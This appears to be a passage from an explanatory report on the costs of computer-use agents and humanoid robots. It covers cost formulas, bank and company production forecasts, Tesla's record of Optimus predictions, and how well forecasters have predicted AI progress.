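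Both arguments can be right. If o3's cost of $350 an hour fell 13-fold a year, the same work would cost less than a human engineer after about five months, or after eight months if it fell 5-fold a year. Ord's argument matters most to anyone who assumes an agent will be affordable on the day it first succeeds at a task.

Companies' total bills can also rise simply because they run more agents. Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026) reports that an agent uses about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat reply, and that the number can vary 30-fold between attempts at the same task. Estrada's *McKinsey: Cheaper AI models, bigger AI bills* (2026) reports that savings per token aren't reaching companies' profits.

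Tokens also make up only 20–25% of the variable cost of running an agent, according to a McKinsey figure that Nexithon Technologies cites, so even free tokens would cut that cost by a quarter at most. Nexithon also describes an experiment in which changing the software that coordinates the agents cut the cost of a task by 41% with the same models.

Checking the agent's work limits the savings further. For the $20 task that costs $1 to attempt and $4 to check, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time brings the average cost to $9. Cutting the model fee 13-fold lowers that to $8.08, while using a more capable model that succeeds 95% of the time, at the original fee, lowers it to $6.

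### Cheaper robots and more productive robots

A company can switch all its computer-use agents to a better model on the day it comes out. A drop in robot prices lowers the cost only of new purchases, not of the Digit robots a warehouse bought last year. But a software update can make every robot already in service more productive.

The general cost formula gives the value of such an update. Suppose a customer buys a Digit v5 at Agility's planned prices and runs it 120 hours a week at half a person's speed:

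| Change | Yearly cost | Human-equivalent hours a year | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80,000 | 3,120 | $25.64 |
| Robot's price halved to $100,000 | $60,000 | 3,120 | $19.23 |
| Robot is free | $40,000 | 3,120 | $12.82 |
| Productivity ratio doubled to 1 | $80,000 | 6,240 | $12.82 |

Doubling the robot's output saves as much per hour as getting the robot for free. A lower purchase price doesn't reduce the fees for deployment, software and maintenance, but doubling output spreads every cost over twice as much work. It therefore saves more than halving the purchase price, unless the robot has no other costs, in which case the savings are equal.

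For a customer with 1,000 Digits working at half speed, an update that doubled their output would be worth as much as 1,000 more robots, which would cost $220 million to buy and deploy. This assumes the customer has enough work to use the extra output.

Gains of this size are possible. Physical Intelligence more than doubled the output of its robots on some difficult tasks by letting them learn from practice, with no change to the hardware. But software can't make a motor stronger or a worn hand last longer, and a robot that already works at a person's speed may have little left to gain.

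Cheaper tokens help much less with robots than with computer-use agents. Many robots run their AI models on built-in computers, and computers and controllers make up only 10–15% of the cost of a humanoid's parts. Robots need more capable AI, especially for handling unfamiliar objects, and the 13-fold figure doesn't measure capability.

RethinkX roughly estimates that the cost of a given robot capability will fall at least tenfold every eight years. Cheaper hardware alone is unlikely to achieve that. At a 15% learning rate, a tenfold fall in cost takes about 14 doublings of cumulative production, or more than 900 million robots. If better software raised the productivity ratio from 0.4 to 0.8, hardware costs would have to fall only fivefold, which takes about ten doublings, or roughly 50 million robots.

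Falling prices can also slow sales. If Digit's price fell by 15% a year, a customer could save $30,000 by waiting a year to buy. Waiting would be better for a customer that runs the robot for a single 40-hour shift each week, because even a robot as fast as a person would save only $27,440 in wages after fees in the first year. A customer that runs it 120 hours a week would do better to buy now, because waiting would lose it $154,320 in wage savings after fees. If most customers run a single shift, production will take longer to double, and the cost reductions that come with each doubling will arrive later.

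## When do forecasters expect cheap robots and agents, and how good is their record?

Bank forecasts for 2030 range from about 250,000 to 1 million humanoids a year. Over the past two years, most forecasters have underestimated AI software. Tesla has been too optimistic about robots, and has repeatedly postponed the date when other companies can buy its Optimus humanoid.

### Forecasts of price and volume

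Some forecasters count the robots sold in a year, others count the robots in use, and Gartner counts the companies that have moved beyond trials.

| Forecaster | Date | Price | Number | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | January 2024 | About $27,000 on average in 2035 | 250,000 sold in 2030, 1.4 million in 2035 | Parts keep getting cheaper, and industry buys first |
| Morgan Stanley | May 2025 | $50,000 in rich countries in 2050 | 1 billion in use in 2050 | Employers adopt slowly until the mid-2030s, then quickly |
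| Bank of America | 2025 | $13,000–17,000 for parts in 2030–2035 | 1 million sold in 2030, 3 billion in use in 2060 | Chinese parts get cheaper, and households buy robots |
| Roland Berger | 2026 | $20,000–30,000 in 2035 | No forecast | Makers reach mass production |
| Gartner | January 2026 | No forecast | Fewer than 20 companies using them in production by 2028 | Other robots suit factories and warehouses better |
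| Agility | September 2026 | $200,000 for Digit v5 | 800 in 2027, 7,000 by 2030, up to 25,000 by 2035 | Customers run robots for long hours |
| JPMorgan | November 2026 | No forecast | 300,000–400,000 made in the United States in 2030 | American factories expand quickly |

Goldman's forecast of $38 billion in sales and 1.4 million robots implies an average price of about $27,000. Morgan Stanley expects prices as low as $15,000 in poorer countries that rely on Chinese parts.

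A low price alone wouldn't confirm any of these forecasts. Unitree already sells its G1 in China for about $12,300, less than any price in the table, but the robot can't do the range of paid work the forecasters have in mind.

Most of the forecasters gain if people believe them. Banks earn fees when robot makers list their shares and when clients trade them, and Roland Berger advises manufacturers that might invest in robots. Gartner sells advice to companies that buy technology, which have more use for a warning. Agility has the most direct interest. Crowe calculates that 25,000 robots would bring it $2.55 billion a year at its planned rent, more than 1,400 times its 2025 revenue. The merger that took Agility public valued it at $2.5 billion, so its investors have already paid for much of that growth.

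Shipments so far suggest that the banks' totals for 2030 are possible. Counterpoint expects just over 50,000 humanoids to ship in 2026, at least three times as many as in 2025. Reaching Goldman's 250,000 from there would take growth of about 50% a year, and reaching Bank of America's million would take about 110%.

But Goldman expected almost all of the 250,000 robots in its forecast to do industrial work. Factories and warehouses took about 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026, which would be roughly 9,000 robots over a full year. Going from 9,000 to 250,000 in four years would require growth of about 130% a year. Goldman may therefore have underestimated total shipments but overestimated how many robots will do industrial work.

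JPMorgan's forecast also implies that Tesla's line in Fremont, California, will run at less than half its capacity in 2030. Tesla designed the line to make a million robots a year, and JPMorgan expects the whole country to make 400,000 at most.

### Tesla's record with Optimus

Elon Musk has given dates for Optimus since 2021, long enough to compare them with what happened.

| Date | What Musk predicted | What happened |
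|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Tesla showed prototypes in September 2022 |
| April 2022 | Production of the first version in 2023 | Production on a high-volume line began in 2026 |
| September 2022 | A price below $20,000, with deliveries in three to five years | No outside deliveries yet |
| April 2024 | Sales outside Tesla by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Deliveries to other companies in the second half of 2026 | Postponed to around the end of 2027 |
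| March 2025 | About 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 | Almost certainly missed in both years |
| October 2025 | A production line running before the end of 2026 | Achieved |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

Musk was right about the prototype and the production line. Most of his missed forecasts were about how soon Tesla would make useful robots in quantity or sell them. In April 2024, he expected outside sales in 20 months. In October 2026, they were still expected to be about 14 months away, so the wait had shortened by only six months in two and a half years. The September 2022 forecast was closer because it allowed up to five years. Deliveries at the end of 2027 would miss that limit by about three months.

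Longport, an investor news service, reports that Tesla originally planned mass production for 2025. Techyes, in *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*, considers it unlikely that Tesla made 5,000 robots that year. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, cites a report by The Information that output rose from a few dozen robots a week in spring 2026 to several hundred in August. Even 1,000 a week from August to December would total only about 22,000, less than half of Musk's figure of 50,000.

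Tesla uses most of these robots in-house for testing, training and data collection. Those working in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. They also aren't the version Tesla intends to sell, which still has to pass stricter durability tests. A count of robots built would therefore make Optimus look much closer to commercial use than it is.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, covers Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, where Musk described the remaining problems. Tesla has begun production at Fremont and installed most of the line, but reaching 20,000 robots a week will take at least another year because parts of the design are still changing. The AI, the hands and the robot's reliability still need work. Fingers, for example, have to be soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use. Musk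 expects to solve these problems around the end of 2027 and then deliver to other companies, starting with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs.

易 reports that Tesla's accounts list no Optimus output, orders or revenue, and that Musk told investors not to expect large sales in 2027. In December he again said that large-scale production would come around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). Hale (2026) notes in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that Musk did not say how many robots that meant.

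Nobody can check Musk's price yet, because Tesla hasn't sold an Optimus to an outside customer. He raised it to $20,000–30,000 in October 2024. The parts of the Gen 2 robot cost an estimated $55,000, and that cost would have to fall to perhaps $20,000 to support his price. If it falls 15% with each doubling of cumulative production, this would take just over six doublings, or about 700,000 robots if Tesla has made 10,000 so far. The price is therefore plausible only if the volume forecast comes true first.

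Musk gains when optimism about Optimus raises Tesla's share price, which gives him a reason to make optimistic forecasts. He also has a reason to meet them, because the pay plan that shareholders approved in November 2025 includes a target of delivering one million robots.

### The case for much faster growth

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that robot production could eventually grow much faster than the banks expect. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) starts from a future in which AI can do all the mental work in industry, including design, planning and management. Growth then speeds up in three stages:

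1. AI directs human workers, telling each one what to do and how. This could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robots and more factories. With existing physical technology, the whole system could copy itself about once a year.
3. Microscopic machines take over much of the building and copy themselves in days or weeks.

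The third stage depends on technology that doesn't exist, but the second needs only better AI and a great many ordinary machines. The table shows how much the doubling time matters, assuming there are 50,000 humanoids at the end of 2026 and none wear out.

| Time for the number of robots to double | 1 million robots | 1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 2034 | 2050 |
| 12 months | 2031 | 2041 |
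| 6 months | 2029 | 2034 |

In the first row, the number of robots reaches a billion in the same year as in Morgan Stanley's forecast. With Forethought's yearly doubling, it would reach a billion only about nine years earlier. Most of the disagreement is about whether growth can continue at that pace once there are millions of robots, and whether it could then accelerate.

Yearly doubling has a precedent in heavy industry. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, which is four doublings in four years. Car companies helped by converting their plants to make aircraft engines and parts.

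Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, argues that car factories could be converted to make robots. Tesla's Fremont plant offers a rough guide to how many. Tesla replaced its Model S and Model X line there, which could make about 100,000 cars a year, with one designed to make ten times as many robots. The world makes about 90 million vehicles a year, so converting all of that production at the same ratio would yield about 900 million robots a year.

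AI could also improve the machines themselves. An AI system could simulate thousands of designs for a joint, choose ones that use fewer scarce parts, and redesign the factory to suit them. If this also raised each new robot's output, the amount of work robots do would grow faster than the number of robots.

### What could slow it down

Factory space is the easiest part of building 900 million humanoids. Their actuators would need 18 to 36 billion precision gearboxes or screws, 5,000 to 10,000 times as many as were used in the industrial robots installed in 2025. Suppliers would have to double their output 12 or 13 times, which would take more than a decade even if output doubled every year.

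Tesla already faces this problem on a small scale. Musk says that Optimus has about 10,000 parts and that the slowest part of the supply chain will determine the pace of production, according to 易. Lambert reports misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers that can't maintain quality at higher volumes. Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X in May 2026, and the new line won't reach full speed before October 2027. Converting one plant will therefore take at least 17 months, even with a workforce that already knew how to mass-produce cars.

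Better AI could shorten the design work, but makers still have to test each design. To learn whether a robot hand will last a year, a maker can wear it out sooner with heavier loads or test hundreds of hands at once. But heavier loads may cause different failures from normal use, and testing 100 hands for three days won't reveal a crack that appears after six months. If each redesign needs several months of testing, testing will take up most of the development time even if AI can produce a new design every day.

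New factories, mines and power stations also need permits. A billion robots that each used half a kilowatt for 120 hours a week would consume about 3,100 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a tenth of the world's electricity. Governments can approve projects much faster when they think them urgent, as they did during the Second World War. They may also slow things down if robots displace many workers or injure people.

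Insufficient demand is a weaker objection at first and a stronger one later. Selling a million robots a year at $25,000 each would require buyers to spend only $25 billion, about Tesla's current quarterly revenue. A billion robots working at half a person's speed for 120 hours a week would do as much work as 1.5 billion people working 40 hours. Wages for the same jobs would probably fall well before then, which would make robots harder to justify. Forethought would reply that robots can build factories and more robots, so production need not depend on existing jobs. Investors would still have to expect a return on all that output.

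The main weakness of the argument in 2026 is that it starts with robots that can build factories by themselves, while current robots still need supervision to work in one. If AI solves that problem, yearly doubling would be fast but not unprecedented. Until then, extra production capacity mostly lets manufacturers build more robots that can't do the work.

### Forecasts for computer-use agents

Forecasts for computer-use agents are easier to check because many name a test, a score and a date. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included two forecasts for OSWorld, a test of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. In early 2025 a survey asked 421 people, mostly early in AI careers, to predict the OSWorld score at the end of the year.

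| Forecast | Predicted score | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 65% | August 2025 | 69.9% in early October |
| *AI 2027* | 80%, by an unreleased model | December 2025 | 72.6%, the best public score |
| Survey median | 60% | December 2025 | 72.6% |

The first forecast shows that an early check can mislead. In July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* predicted that OpenAI's new ChatGPT agent would fall short of 65%. By autumn, *Checking in on AI-2027* had found an agent built on GPT-5 that passed 65%, and concluded that the milestone was reached weeks rather than months late.

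The second forecast can't be settled because companies don't publish all the scores of their unreleased models. Public models fell short of 80% in December, but the best score had reached 90.2% by August 2026, so they reached 80% at most eight months late. Epoch AI also warns that the test's makers keep revising its instructions, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare.

The survey respondents underestimated how well AI would do on OSWorld, although half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that they predicted most other test results well but greatly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

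*AI 2027* also predicted that in mid-2025 computer-use agents would struggle to become widely used, and that the best would cost hundreds of dollars a month and be unreliable in practice. Companies would nevertheless find ways to use AI agents in their work. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) judges all of this broadly correct. The forecasters were grading their own work, but they graded the numerical forecasts harshly enough to be credible. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

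Revenue was an exception, as it was in the survey. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a forecast of $18 billion. But much of the growth in AI revenue came from products other than agents that operate office software. These include coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which the AI Futures Project cites as earning over $500 million a year by September 2025. An agent's high OSWorld score and its maker's high revenue are therefore not evidence that companies have automated office work such as entering invoices.

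### Almost everyone underestimated AI

Most forecasters remained too cautious about software into 2026. In October, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and not by much.

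Some of the misses were large. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September 2026. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

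*AI 2027* now looks more accurate than it did at the start of the year. Todd puts actual progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, citing an August update by its writers. That update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), moved their forecasts for the automation of coding slightly earlier.

Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees there hasn't been one. They were right even though they underestimated the AI, perhaps because employers take time to change how they work. A forecast that an agent will pass a test next year may therefore deserve more trust than one that it will replace a tenth of a company's staff.

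### Does this record carry over to robots?

Robots should benefit from some of the progress that surprised forecasters. For example, Figure's results in unfamiliar homes improved almost sevenfold when it trained its model on more recordings of people. If robot control improves as quickly as mathematics did, forecasts based on today's 50% productivity will soon look too low.

However, most of the forecasts Todd scored concern software, whereas a better robot also needs parts, a production line and somebody to install it. Training data is also scarcer for robots. In *Musk says training Tesla’s Optimus robots is like raising a toddler*, Stanciuc (2026) describes 10,000 to 20,000 practice robots, which would equal 20–40% of the humanoid shipments that Counterpoint expects worldwide in 2026.

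This is why a forecast may look accurate when judged by shipments but not when judged by useful work. Shipments have grown quickly because universities, performers and AI developers can use robots that are slow or unreliable. Bank of America predicted 18,000 shipments for 2025, fairly close to the 13,000 to 16,000 that market researchers later counted. But GXO still expects to wait a couple of years for a return. No widely used test measures robots' useful work the way OSWorld tests agents on desktop tasks, so forecasters have had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

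Todd's rule of thumb is that when AI company leaders say something will happen in six months, it will take six to 18. By that rule, Musk's October statement means Tesla would first deliver Optimus to other companies between the end of 2027 and the spring of 2030, and GXO's return would come between 2028 and 2032. The later half of each range seems more likely, because a software company can fix a mistake with an update, while a robot maker has to redesign hands that wear out, change its production line and test the new hands.
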